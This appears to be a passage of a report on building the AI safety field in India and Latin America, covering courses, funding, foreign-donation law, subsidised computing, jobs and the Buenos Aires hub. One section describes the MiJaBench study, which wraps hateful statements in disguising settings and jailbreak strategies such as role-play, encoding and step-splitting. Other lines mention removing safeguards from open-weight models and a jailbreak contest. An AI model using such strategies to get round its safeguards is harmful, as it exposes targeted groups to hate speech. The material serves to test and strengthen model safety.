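Axiom Futures, which the charity Impact Academy incubated, offered a course in 2024 to people who did not attend IIT Delhi. Its announcement, *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024), invited undergraduates, graduate students, young professionals and school pupils with a demonstrated interest. The course was mainly for Indians at home and abroad, but people from other countries could apply. Participants would complete a module and discuss it in a seminar each week, and some would go on to their own projects. Axiom also wanted students of economics, law and public policy, who would have few ways into the field through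 a computer science department.

Axiom Futures also ran a more ambitious programme that summer, the Summer Pilot Fellowship, which paired advanced students and working professionals with mentors from leading safety laboratories and institutions for two months of full-time research. Fellows received a stipend, housing and office space, so they did not have to choose between the fellowship and a paid summer job. It is the only programme in the table that paid people to do alignment research. It is unclear whether Axiom ran it again.

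AI Safety India, a volunteer group, announced a ten-week online course the following year. Its *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program) Global Cohort* (2025) describes eight weeks of lessons and a two-week project, in groups of five to ten. Students would need six to ten hours a week, and more during the project. They would need no background in AI safety, though some knowledge of Python programming would help.

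The organisers thought existing introductions taught theory without showing people how to use it, so they added coding exercises and small projects to each week's reading. They hoped to get more than 100 people started on practical research, according to AI Safety India's funding application, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*. Their minimum budget was $6,710, or about $67 each for 100 participants. Almost 90 per cent of it was for software, including subscriptions to two competing video-call services, though a volunteer course could do without much of the software.

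The application raised no money. AI Safety India had said that even with the minimum budget all its teachers and organisers would be volunteers, and that the team was already "sort of Overloaded". It's not clear whether the course went ahead as planned. The group intended to follow it with an in-person research fellowship in India and then help participants write and submit papers, but no sign of either turned up.

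A volunteer group like this one has no full-time staff to count, which may be one reason the 2025 headcount had no Indian entries.

Other online courses have a longer record. *Better Futures Fellowship* reports that the organisers of one free remote programme have had 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants in their AI safety courses over 11 rounds. The number from India is not public. For a student at a college with no group, a course that runs repeatedly is safer than waiting for an Indian one to return, but less likely to introduce them to anyone nearby.

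*AI Championship affirmed by Prof Stuart Russell* proposes an AI safety competition for Indian middle schools, beginning with a pilot for 1,500 pupils. The organisers were still looking for money for the pilot.

### The Ooty retreat

The best-documented Indian programme is a week-long retreat in Ooty, a hill town in Tamil Nadu. *Invitation to an IRL retreat on AI x risks* (2025) dates the first to June 2024. For the second, in June 2025, the organisers each held separate video interviews with applicants to reduce bias, and chose 15 of the 25.

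Participants paid about $35 each (then about ₹3,000) for the week and got three meals a day. That is low by the organisers' estimate of ₹500 to ₹1,000 per person per day. The organisers considered themselves very lucky to have the venue, so another group might have to charge more.

The retreat was not mainly for students. When the invitation went out, those already signed up included company founders, former participants in AI Safety Camp (an online research programme) and people from the effective altruism and rationality communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationality community is a loosely connected group interested in clear reasoning. Many members of both consider advanced AI a major risk.

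Some sessions taught skills a safety researcher could use. In one workshop, participants estimated probabilities, revised them as new evidence arrived and compared the results using Brier scores, which measure how far forecasts were from what happened. Others heard an introduction to how language models work. One team built a game in which a language model simulates how officials and other groups respond to AI-generated misinformation during an election. Safety training took up much less than the full week in Ooty, as the programme also included yoga, meditation, hiking and a talk on Buddhism and AI.

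Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence as institutions stop needing them, was the most popular threat model. *Reflections from Ooty Retreat 2.0* records an argument that smaller cultures are already experiencing something similar, as the internet, English and fast food displace their customs. For future events, the organisers wanted to work with local charities and help disempowered people nearby, to make the discussion less abstract. This is a small sign that the concept can connect catastrophic-risk work with present harms, as some of its supporters hope.

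The organisers reported that beginners and experts shared the same sessions, so experienced people sat through basic explanations while newcomers got lost in advanced discussions. The IIT Delhi fellowship's three groups were designed to avoid this problem. Sessions also ran late, and the organisers found that they could not both run the event and take part in it.

When the organisers wrote their account, several projects were still under way, including the election game, a document comparing scenarios for advanced AI, and a plan for education in a world where machine intelligence is cheap. None was a research paper. The organisers planned smaller events in Bangalore and an improved retreat in 2026.

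### Online events and hackathons

Online events attract more people than campus meetups but require less commitment. BlueDot Impact held one for India on Zoom two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with a little over two hours of short talks and networking. *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026) lists 107 people as going. The event was for professionals, researchers and organisers, so this figure does not measure student interest in the field.

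AI Safety Community Events had earlier held a one-hour meeting, *AI Safety Meet-Up India*, which was easier for beginners to join because it had no entry requirements. The speaker, Vibhav Mittal, a lawyer and fellow at CeRAI, planned to talk about India's approach to AI safety and openings in governance. Speed networking followed, giving newcomers a chance to meet each other.

Adding up attendance at such events would exaggerate the community's size, because the same people go to many of them. *Field Notes from India #1* calls the community "a village" and complains that since the summit someone has proposed a new gathering every week. Almost none of these proposals explain who will continue the work afterwards.

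A planned online hackathon could have the same problem. Ankur Pandey, a software entrepreneur who has also organised safety events in India, has funding for the hackathon and wants participants to build tools that hold AI developers to account, help people reason about evidence or meet Indian needs. He believes that India's technology workers prefer building products to writing papers, and that a hackathon would suit them better than a research course. He also expects that some teams will not finish and that organisations may forget even good prototypes. If the event succeeds, he hopes to start a fellowship so that the best teams can continue their work.

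### From a first reading group to a first paper

Aditya Raj, the founder of AI Safety India, is one of the few people whose path from a campus group to a research programme is documented. He started an effective altruism group at NIT Agartala. According to AI Safety India's funding application, he taught two introductory courses there with 20 participants each and ran a book club for three years. He also completed BlueDot courses on AI safety, governance and writing, took part in a Hungarian safety group's programme, and led discussions on alignment for another training programme, AI Safety Collab. He placed in the top 30 in a contest to break AI models' safeguards.

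Raj now describes himself as a fellow of SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Neither his profile nor the funding application lists a published paper or a paid job in safety research. He learned to organise people on an Indian campus, but much of his safety training came from organisations abroad.

A student starting in late 2026 would find gaps at every step.

| Step | Available in India | Missing |
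|---|---|---|
| First reading group | A city group in Ahmedabad | A campus group known to be active |
| Introductory course | The IIIT Hyderabad and IIT Madras course; three other courses announced from 2023 to 2025 | A confirmed next round of any of the three |
| First supervised project | A professor willing to supervise one | A regular programme open to students from any college |
| Full-time research training | Axiom's fellowship in 2024 | A confirmed later round, or a replacement |
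| Doctorate or job | A few professors and occasional vacancies | A faculty post reserved for alignment or dangerous-capability testing |

The first two gaps are the easiest to get around, because reading lists and courses are available online. Finding a supervisor is harder. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building* reports that people in India miss opportunities because they lack research training, and that many drop out after months without visible progress while their friends advance in ordinary jobs.

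Some students do safety research at their own university. Students built the Ashoka classroom benchmark and apparently co-wrote the BITS Pilani paper on evaluation awareness, although no student safety group was found at BITS. A supervised project can therefore lead to a safety paper without a club. But students elsewhere cannot count on finding a professor with the right interests, and a club could at least help them look for one.

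Otherwise, the student has to compete for places in international programmes. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are remote, so students can take part from India. In-person places can be very scarce. A three-month research fellowship in Cape Town included at least one participant from India, but it accepted about one in 100 applicants for its ten places, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

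Students who prefer policy have more options in India. *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India* (2026) describes a one-year, full-time programme in New Delhi for recent graduates. Legal School's *Transforming Society Through AI Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes a six-month online fellowship with two Indian organisations for postgraduates, researchers and people early in their careers. Both would teach students policy research, but neither is mainly about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie programme also covers semiconductors, space and cybersecurity, and the online fellowship is about AI's social and economic effects in India.

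## Funding, computing power and jobs

The main shortage for AI safety work in India is probably paid positions. The government offers tens of thousands of subsidised processors, many of them idle, and some international donors to the field have large budgets. Neither helps much if no Indian institution will give a safety researcher a job lasting several years. Access to unreleased models is even scarcer, but only some research needs it.

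### Who pays for safety work

In Latin America, foreign philanthropy pays for most of the work on catastrophic risk. The main donor has been Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has given roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants, according to an informal estimate. The Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds and Manifund, a website where donors back small projects, have supported community programmes. All four funders have ties to effective altruism.

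Public research agencies, such as CNPq in Brazil, CONICET in Argentina and ANID in Chile, fund AI research but have no identifiable safety programme. A professor can propose a safety project, but it has to compete with proposals for every other use of AI. The largest regional grants have gone to LatamGPT, an open language model trained on Latin American texts. Its backers include the development bank CAF and Amazon Web Services, and its main purpose is to give the region its own model.

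In India, the government and companies are the most visible funders. Most of their recorded grants, such as Google's $1 million for CeRAI, are for responsible AI. The IndiaAI Mission also supports students directly, with IANS (2026) reporting 500 doctoral scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. A doctoral award could pay for several years of alignment research if the student found a willing supervisor, but there is no public count of recipients working on safety.

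Other public science budgets are far larger than the mission's ₹20.46 crore for safety. Financial Express lists ₹750.6 crore in 2025–26 for a national programme on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and ₹20,000 crore for a research and innovation scheme. Neither appears to include an AI safety programme.

No total is available for philanthropic spending on AI safety in India. The unsuccessful application by AI Safety India gives an idea of the sums that small groups seek. The group asked for at least $6,710 and preferably $34,210, of which $25,000 was for staff. The programme director would have earned $5,000 for ten weeks at 25 hours a week, or $20 an hour. The group's members had paid for their earlier activities themselves. One failed application is weak evidence that donors neglect India, since donors may have disliked this particular plan.

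The field has much more money elsewhere. Kairos, which supports student groups and runs the SPAR mentoring programme, had raised $50 million, according to a September 2026 announcement listed in EA Forum's index of posts, *Building the field of AI safety*. That is more than 60 times the estimate for Coefficient Giving's grants in Latin America. Another post in the index, from May 2026, describes the field as "extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers", the people who assess applications. A shortage of grantmakers would probably hurt an unknown group in Agartala more than a group in Oxford, because grantmakers are more likely to know the Oxford organisers already.

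### What happens when a main funder fails

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and its Future Fund had promised money to many projects on catastrophic risk. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it might not pay them. In Latin America, the effects continued into 2023, when organisers cancelled outreach across the region's effective altruism community.

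A local group with only one funder can't easily survive such a shock. Its staff may have no other AI safety employer nearby, and a university is unlikely to take over their salaries at short notice. The bankrupt company's estate also demanded that grantees return money they had already received. A small charity that had spent its grant on a course could not have returned the money.

Funding can also change without a scandal. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was passing its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos. Groups that had dealt with Open Philanthropy then had to convince Kairos. The change may have improved the service, but organisers in the Global South had no control over it.

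Reliance on a few American donors also creates a political problem. A Brazilian ministry or university may hesitate to work with a group that seems to promote a foreign agenda, even if its research is sound. A second donor from the same movement would protect the group if the first went bankrupt, but would do little to change that impression. Money from a local university or science agency would help with both problems.

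### India's rules on foreign donations

A student group in India generally needs approval from the home ministry before it can accept a grant from Coefficient Giving or Kairos. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 requires this of most organisations with a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme. Parliament tightened the law in 2020, and violations can lead to prison.

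The Act offers two main routes to foreign funding, registration and prior permission. Registration lasts five years and allows an organisation to accept money from different foreign donors. The applicant must normally have existed for three years and spent at least ₹15 lakh (₹1.5 million) on its main activities in that time. Prior permission covers a stated amount from a particular donor for a particular project. A new organisation can use it, but needs a written commitment from the donor and must apply again for a different grant.

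At ₹87 to the dollar, the spending threshold is about $17,000. To reach it, AI Safety India would have had to run its minimum course about two and a half times with Indian money. A campus club usually cannot apply at all, because it is not a legal entity.

Approved organisations face further restrictions:

- They must receive foreign donations through an account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi.
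- They can't pass the money on to another organisation, even a registered one.
- They can spend no more than 20 per cent of it on administration, which includes rent and managers' pay. The pay of trainers and some research staff can fall outside this limit if the organisation mainly does research or training.

Because of the ban on passing money on, an established Indian charity cannot receive a grant for a new group and forward it, as is common in other countries. A charity with approval could instead run the course itself and hire the organisers. It would then be responsible for their work, and a foreign donor would have to persuade it to take on the project.

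Public universities have an easier route. The home ministry has exempted certain government-owned bodies whose accounts the national auditor must examine, which should cover the IITs. A professor could therefore receive a foreign grant through the institute and use it for a student programme. The organisers would need the professor's backing and the institute's consent, and might have to wait for its accounts office to release each payment.

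An individual student can generally accept a foreign stipend for a fellowship. An organiser who takes a grant into a personal account to run a course faces more legal risk, because the course could count as an educational programme. Legal advice might cost a noticeable share of a small grant. The Act does not cover donations from Indian citizens and most Indian-owned companies, but no known Indian donor to AI safety is comparable to Coefficient Giving.

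### How the subsidised computing scheme works

Private companies own the processors in India's national scheme and bid to rent them out through a government portal. The lowest bid for each type of processor sets its price, and the government can pay part of an approved user's bill. In March 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the lowest bids averaged ₹115 per processor-hour and that it would pay up to 40 per cent (Rajya Sabha, 2025). With the full contribution, a user would pay about ₹69, close to the average of ₹65 that officials now quote.

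A team might retrain an open-weight model to test whether a user could remove its safeguards. Using eight processors for 100 hours would cost ₹52,000 at the average subsidised rate. The price depends heavily on the type of processor. siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* gives a price of ₹92 per processor-hour for Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip used to train large models. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser lists an unsubsidised price of about ₹168 for AMD's MI300X. The table compares these prices with the Centre for Society and Policy's range for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, on foreign cloud services.

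| Option | ₹ per processor-hour | Cost of 800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average subsidised price | 65 | ₹52,000 |
| Nvidia H100, subsidised | 92 | ₹73,600 |
| Average lowest bid, no subsidy | 115 | ₹92,000 |
| AMD MI300X, no subsidy | 168 | ₹134,400 |
| Nvidia A100 on a foreign cloud | 325–363 | ₹260,000–290,400 |

The experiment would take just over four days, within the scheme's seven-day limit on a lease, but a longer run might exceed it. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh quotes Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, who says the limit creates a "real operational risk" for teams that adapt existing models.

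Some safety projects need less than this. The IndicGuard team trained its filter on two modest processors. Others need credit for querying foreign models such as ChatGPT, which the portal does not appear to offer, although it rents out processors, storage and software.

The subsidy also favours building models over testing them. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, companies selected to build foundation models (large models that others can adapt) get free computing, while other users can get 40 per cent off. A safety team studying one of those models would presumably have to pay the remaining 60 per cent.

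### Can students and safety projects get the processors?

Students may apply, but few have received computing time. IANS gives the March 2026 breakdown of the 190 projects approved by then:

| Type of applicant | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 78 | 41% |
| Start-ups and small businesses | 46 | 24% |
| Early-stage start-ups | 30 | 16% |
| Academics and researchers | 27 | 14% |
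| Students | 5 | 3% |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2% |

By August 2026 the total had risen to 237, but the newer figure has no breakdown. The government also does not publish a count of safety projects, so their share is unknown.

A student registers on the portal, and an official at their institution confirms their eligibility. The student then submits a proposal with a technical plan, the expected benefits and a list of the services needed. IndiaAI states on the portal that it automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 processor-hours. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, however, automatic approval is limited to users who pay the full price. A committee reviews any request for a subsidy, considering the project's clarity, national importance and social value, as well as the team's experience.

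On that account, the team in the example could get its 800 hours quickly for ₹92,000 or apply to pay ₹52,000. The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes decisions around the 10th of the next month. An applicant therefore waits about two to six weeks, which is manageable for a doctoral project but awkward for a weekend hackathon, and then has 30 days to start using the processors.

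Independent safety groups have a harder time getting computing power through IndiaAI. Its list of eligible users covers academics, students, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies, but has no category for charities. The conditions for start-ups include experience in AI and either ₹50 lakh in yearly revenue or ₹1 crore in funding. A volunteer group would probably have to apply through a university researcher.

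Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, suggested to Singh that researchers in multilingual language technology and safety should get a basic allocation of computing power with "minimal friction". This would cost little because many of the processors are unused. The government does not appear to have adopted the idea.

### Why so many processors are idle

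Estimates of the share of the scheme's processors that are idle vary. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported in February that 15,114 of about 40,000 processors were in use, leaving 62 per cent idle. Financial Express quotes a later report as saying that "nearly 80%" were unused. The scheme had grown to more than 45,000 processors by June, which could explain part of the difference. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

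The official usage figures are also hard to reconcile. The government had approved 93 lakh (9.3 million) processor-hours by the end of July 2026, which 45,000 processors running continuously would supply in less than nine days. But the Centre for Society and Policy found that the mission had already committed about ₹440 crore in subsidies by November 2025. Dividing that sum by 93 lakh hours gives ₹473 an hour, several times the full price of most processors in the scheme. The two figures may cover different projects, or one may be wrong.

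The Takshashila Institution suspects that paperwork keeps users away. It proposes vouchers that researchers could spend at any approved cloud provider, on condition that they release the resulting models and data. That condition would suit a benchmark for bias, but safety research would need an exception, since nobody should publish a model after removing its safeguards.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, puts more weight on weak demand, according to Financial Express. Large Indian IT companies mostly use global clouds, few start-ups train their own models, and many popular AI products run abroad. Faster approval would help a student but would not create enough demand to use tens of thousands of processors. The government now plans to let suppliers sell computing time to foreign customers at commercial rates. In the next round, which covers 10,000 more processors, it also plans to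 buy five years of computing time in advance and distribute it to applicants.

For safety research, suitable data and trained people seem harder to find than chips. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper without government help, but good data in Indian languages has to be deliberately produced. IndicGuard's examples are mostly machine-translated, which supports his point. Subbarao also sees a shortage of researchers who can study how models work internally.

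### What access to unreleased models adds

If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. A version without the filters lets the tester measure the ability itself. If testing happens before release, a bad result can still delay the launch or lead to stronger safeguards.

Outside teams can do some safety research on open-weight models without the developer's permission. A team in Pune, for example, can retrain one and inspect its internal calculations. But the results may not apply to more capable closed models, and the open model will already have been released by the time the team can study it.

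No government body in India, Latin America or Africa is publicly known to have regular access to leading American models before release. China is a partial exception within the Global South, because it has its own developers and requires security assessments for many public AI services. Individuals elsewhere sometimes get temporary access. OpenAI, for example, recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o in 2024. These testers can find serious faults, but the developer chooses them and can restrict what they publish, and their governments gain no lasting right to test.

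India could begin by safety-testing the models it pays for. The IndiaAI Mission supports 12 organisations and consortia that build them. In autumn 2026 MeitY unveiled EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model that can execute code and run on computers without an internet connection. According to Financial Express, researchers and students will have access to it and two smaller models through a government repository. A safety team could ask for the next version before its release. Early testing matters for a model that runs offline, because the developer can't watch for misuse or easily correct every copy. The work would also give Indian testers experience to show a foreign developer, though EKA-1 is much less capable than the leading models.

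### Jobs and pay in India

Nobody appears to have published a count of paid AI safety posts in India. Of the three relevant jobs the government advertised in 2026, only the one at NeGD was mainly for research. CeRAI and a few other university groups also employ people, but their staff lists don't separate work on safety in the narrow sense from other work.

Foreign companies employ an unknown number of AI safety researchers in India. Google and Microsoft have long had research laboratories in Bengaluru, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced Indian offices in 2025. An Indian office may have no safety researchers, since companies also hire there for sales, policy and customer support. None of the four publishes a figure for safety posts in the country. Their safety staff abroad may also include many Indians, but a headcount by location would leave them out of India's total.

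There is no salary survey for AI safety work in India, so the available figures are for research in general. In 2023 the government set its standard fellowship for new doctoral students at ₹37,000 a month, or ₹4.44 lakh a year. Large IT service companies have commonly paid new graduates about ₹3 lakh to ₹4 lakh a year, so the fellowship can compete with an ordinary first job in software. It cannot compete with international technology companies, which can pay several times as much to the top computer science graduates a safety laboratory would most want to hire.

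Job security may matter as much as salary. India's IT industry employs more than six million people, according to siliconindia, so a programmer who loses a job can apply to many other employers. A safety researcher whose one-year grant ends may have to leave the field or the country.

### Does emigration help or harm the region?

No figures exist for the emigration of AI safety researchers. The closest evidence is a tracker of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, produced by MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Almost all of those with a first degree from India were working abroad in 2019, but in 2022 about a fifth were working in India. This suggests that India was keeping more of its researchers, but the tracker covered AI as a whole and included only people who had already published at a high level.

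One argument for emigration is the shortage of supervisors at home. A graduate who joins a safety team in London or San Francisco can learn from experienced colleagues, work with unreleased models and later mentor students remotely. AI Safety India's advisers, for example, include a Harvard doctoral student who studies the internal workings of AI models and another doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science. Researchers at Oracle in the United States created IndicSafe, the 12-language test. An emigrant could also do more inside a leading laboratory than in an unfunded group in Delhi to reduce a catastrophic risk that affects everyone, including people in India.

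The opposing case is that emigrants can no longer do some of the work needed at home. A mentor abroad can comment on a student's paper but can't usually offer a desk, a salary or a degree. A ministry that needs advice on a confidential incident will want someone it can call in, preferably an employee. Emigrants' employers also choose most of their research topics, and a laboratory may have little reason to run tests involving fraud in Odia. If every promising graduate leaves, the next students start without a local supervisor. The same happens in Latin America, where training programmes largely send people to institutions abroad.

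Emigrants may make up for these losses if they give enough time and people at home can use it, but there is little evidence on either point. According to the title of a September 2026 EA Forum post, nobody has run the study needed to tell whether AI safety talent programmes work. Such a study would have to follow participants for several years and compare them with similar applicants who did not get a place. For India or Brazil, it would also have to record where participants live, whom they supervise and whether they return.

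Joint appointments would be more useful than stopping researchers from leaving India, which would be harmful while the country has so few posts to offer them. A researcher could spend part of the year at a foreign laboratory and the rest supervising doctoral students at an Indian university. The university would have to pay for its share of the post, and the laboratory would have to agree on what the researcher may teach and publish.

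## Latin America: active groups, closed programmes and missing institutions

Buenos Aires has an active AI safety training group, but no Latin American government runs a safety institute and no university in the region is known to have a permanent alignment laboratory. Two of the best-known training programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, have closed. The broadest overview of the field is a 2026 survey that one Brazilian author wrote with help from an AI model. The author estimated that the model produced more than a tenth of the text, and warned that coverage of Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean was thin.

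### How the Buenos Aires hub works

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) dates from 2024 and grew out of ML4Good, a safety bootcamp in Brazil. In an undated speech, co-founder Eitan Sprejer, then a physics student, recalled attending the bootcamp. He then started a group called AI Safety Argentina and taught a 12-week introductory course. The community had just over 20 active participants at the time of the speech. By mid-2026 its WhatsApp group had more than 250 members, according to BAISH's funding application, *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*.

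BAISH presents its activities as a four-step route into research.

| Step | Activity | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | A course on alignment, ending with a small project | 13 weeks, about five hours a week |
| Practise | A workshop where participants reprogram the methods of recent safety papers | 2.5 hours each Tuesday, plus about three hours alone |
| Research | Research sprints, many of them hackathons run by Apart Research, a safety organisation | Often a weekend |
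| Launch | The AISAR scholarship, or help finding a job | Six months at 20 hours a week |

Students in the course read at home and use the Friday class for discussion. BAISH says they must attend seven of nine sessions and finish the project to earn a certificate. Both the course and the workshop require good English, which rules out some Argentine students.

Most introductory programmes have no such workshop. Participants who reimplement a paper's method soon discover whether they understood it, and they finish with working code they can adapt to try their own ideas. On alternate Thursdays, a member presents a paper in full, and the hub posts the recording on YouTube.

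By its own count, BAISH has run 12 courses and a research workshop for just over 80 people in total, or about seven per course. Its monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, roughly half of them newcomers, so most people who come to an event do not go on to take a course.

BAISH reports that it helped five members, including directors, get full-time jobs in AI safety and 20 enter fellowships and training programmes elsewhere. The programmes it lists add up to at least 25 places, so some members must have attended more than one. BAISH published these figures in a fundraising appeal, and some of the members might have found their jobs without its help. But none of the Indian programmes described earlier has published comparable results.

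### The AISAR scholarship

AISAR pays advanced students $600 a month to do part-time, in-person safety research and gives them a computing budget, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. They can work on interpretability, evaluations or human oversight of AI. India's standard full-time fellowship for new doctoral students pays less, about $425 a month, although living costs differ.

The AISAR programme began with a $77,000 grant in March 2025. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) names Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé as its leaders and the University of Buenos Aires' Institute of Computer Science as its host. Researchers at the university mentor the students, support that most volunteer groups lack.

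Six scholars took part in the first round, in the second half of 2025, and BAISH expects 15 in the next. Stipends for six people would have cost $21,600, a little over a quarter of the grant. Stipends for 15 would cost $54,000, not counting computing or staff.

### What the hub's members have published

BAISH lists seven works from June to November 2025. Three are research papers:

- One measures how well people could supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
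- Another found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. Some researchers hope to use debates between AI systems to help a weaker judge find the truth, so a debater's persuasiveness matters.
- The third combines several AI judges to predict human preferences more accurately.

The other four are a master's thesis on debate and three hackathon reports. One hackathon team built a toolkit to make tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge harder to game. Another found four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and suggested ten amendments. These topics are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than most recorded work at Indian universities.

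BAISH marks only three people in the author lists as its members: Sprejer, his co-founder Luca De Leo and Joaquín Machulsky, who wrote the thesis. One of the two founders worked on six of the seven pieces. Other authors may have attended the hub's programmes, and AISAR's first scholars had little time to publish before the list ended. But the list gives little evidence so far that beginners regularly become authors through the four-step route.

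The hub is also short of experienced staff. Sixteen volunteers run it, and the directors have donated money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. According to the application, the hub's earlier grants covered daily expenses and could not be spent on salaries. The hub asked for $27,000 to fund one and a half senior posts for six months, or $45,000 for two and a half, which would add a governance lead. The application lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai but does not specify whether that money will fund the posts.

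*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a similar shortage in Colombia, at one of 17 sites in a 2026 hackathon across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Bogotá site drew 179 applications, and 33 people came on the first day, at a cost of $104 per participant. The organiser concluded that the limit was organisers' time rather than talent or money, and hopes to build something like BAISH. In Mexico, AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara for the same hackathon.

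### Two programmes that closed

Condor Camp brought talented Brazilian students together each year to discuss existential risks. One edition focused on AI safety. FGV, a Brazilian university, names seven of its students who attended that edition and two earlier participants who returned as a mentor and a facilitator.

The camp had far more money than BAISH. Open Philanthropy recommended $301,197 in June 2023, and its *Condor Camp summer program for Brazilian students 2024* records another $652,465. Together, these two grants exceed the informal estimate of $800,000 for all the funder's safety grants in Latin America, so that estimate is too low.

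The AI Futures Fellowship took place at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. In *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, AmAristizabal and Fernandez (2023) invited applicants to spend January and February 2024 there. Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor and usually write a research report.

Neither programme's organisers appear to have explained publicly why it ended. The regional survey attributes the closures to the field's small size but gives no details. The collapse of FTX probably did not directly cause them, because both programmes were still expanding or recruiting the following year. Condor Camp's second grant was more than double its first, so it was not short of money at that point, though it may have failed to get a third.

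The Mexican fellowship had a university host, ITAM, but its main staff were two people from Colombia. A programme that small can end when its organisers change jobs, even if the university wants it to continue. There is no evidence either way on whether that happened here.

Closed programmes can still lead to new groups. Condor's organisers helped start impactRIO, a safety group at a university in Rio de Janeiro, in July 2023. Sprejer's experience in Brazil also led to a group in Argentina, which has lasted longer than Condor Camp did in Brazil after its last known grant.

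 The comparison is a loose one, because the camp's closing date is not public.

### MiJaBench: does a model protect every group equally?

A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench to test whether AI models protect some minorities from hate speech better than others. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, assembled each prompt from three parts:

1. **A hateful statement about one group.** The team drew 2,000 statements per group at random from ToxiGen, an English collection, and ToxSyn, a Portuguese one.
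2. **A setting that disguises the request**, such as history or future technology. The team wrote five examples for each of 21 categories, and a language model expanded them into 8,400 settings.
3. **One of four attack strategies.** The prompt gives the model a fictional role, encodes the request in an unusual format, breaks it into steps or presents it as an exercise in logic.

Qwen-3-235B, a large Chinese model, then combined the parts into one prompt. Early versions often contained open questions, which models could answer with a polite correction. The team therefore told Qwen to treat the hateful claim as an established fact, so that the model under test had to refuse or comply.

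The Portuguese prompts are not translations, because hate speech depends on culture. Brito and colleagues give the example of a racist reference to watermelons that is offensive in American English but means nothing in Portuguese. After the team removed 39 faulty prompts, 43,961 remained: 25,981 in English about 13 groups and 17,980 in Portuguese about nine. Six groups appear in both languages, so the prompts cover 16 groups in all.

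The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and 12 open-weight models of various sizes from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Another language model judged whether each of the 615,454 answers was safe or harmful. To calibrate the judge, three bilingual specialists labelled 2,112 answers by hand.

Within a single model, the share of attacks resisted varied by up to 42 per cent depending on the group targeted. One model refused a prompt aimed at Black people but complied with one aimed at people with disabilities. The gaps appeared in both languages and were wider in larger models. The team then retrained a small model of about one billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers. It became much better at resisting attacks, even for groups and strategies missing from the new training data, so a small model can learn a more general rule against hate speech.

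The gaps may not come entirely from the models' safety training. Brito and colleagues conclude that they do because the same attack strategies were used for every group, but the hateful statements differ from group to group. If those about one group are more explicit, a model may refuse them more often without protecting that group more. Comparisons between English and Portuguese have the same weakness, since the statements come from different collections. Qwen also generated the attacks, and smaller Qwen models were among the 14 tested. None of the 14 is among today's leading models.

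Hate speech is part of AI safety in the broad sense, but the result also matters for catastrophic risks. A model that has learned to protect particular groups, but not to recognise harm in general, might also refuse familiar requests about weapons and answer unfamiliar ones.

### Why there is no permanent laboratory

BAISH lists a sister project called Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), which it describes as an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires. FAIR's subjects include alignment, existential risk and evaluations, so the claim that no Latin American university has an alignment laboratory needs qualifying. BAISH mentions no faculty posts or budget for FAIR, so it is unclear whether FAIR could survive the departure of its current researchers.

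Part of the explanation is that the region's oldest safety programmes date only from 2022. A student who took a first course that year could barely have finished a doctorate by now, let alone become a professor with students. People who gain experience often take their next job abroad. Available grants mostly support courses and fellowships, and the public science agencies that could fund a laboratory for many years have no identifiable safety programme.

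A government institute could offer some of the missing jobs. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Brazil announced plans for one that would focus on environmental uses of AI. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have since proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, designed for a country that uses advanced models but does not build them. It would do technical and advisory work but would not regulate companies. The proposal has no legal mandate or budget. India's institute is further along, since the Indian government has at least funded projects and advertised posts.

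Brazil would have some bargaining power with foreign developers. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures showing that Brazil is the third-largest user of ChatGPT, after the United States and India.

### Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338

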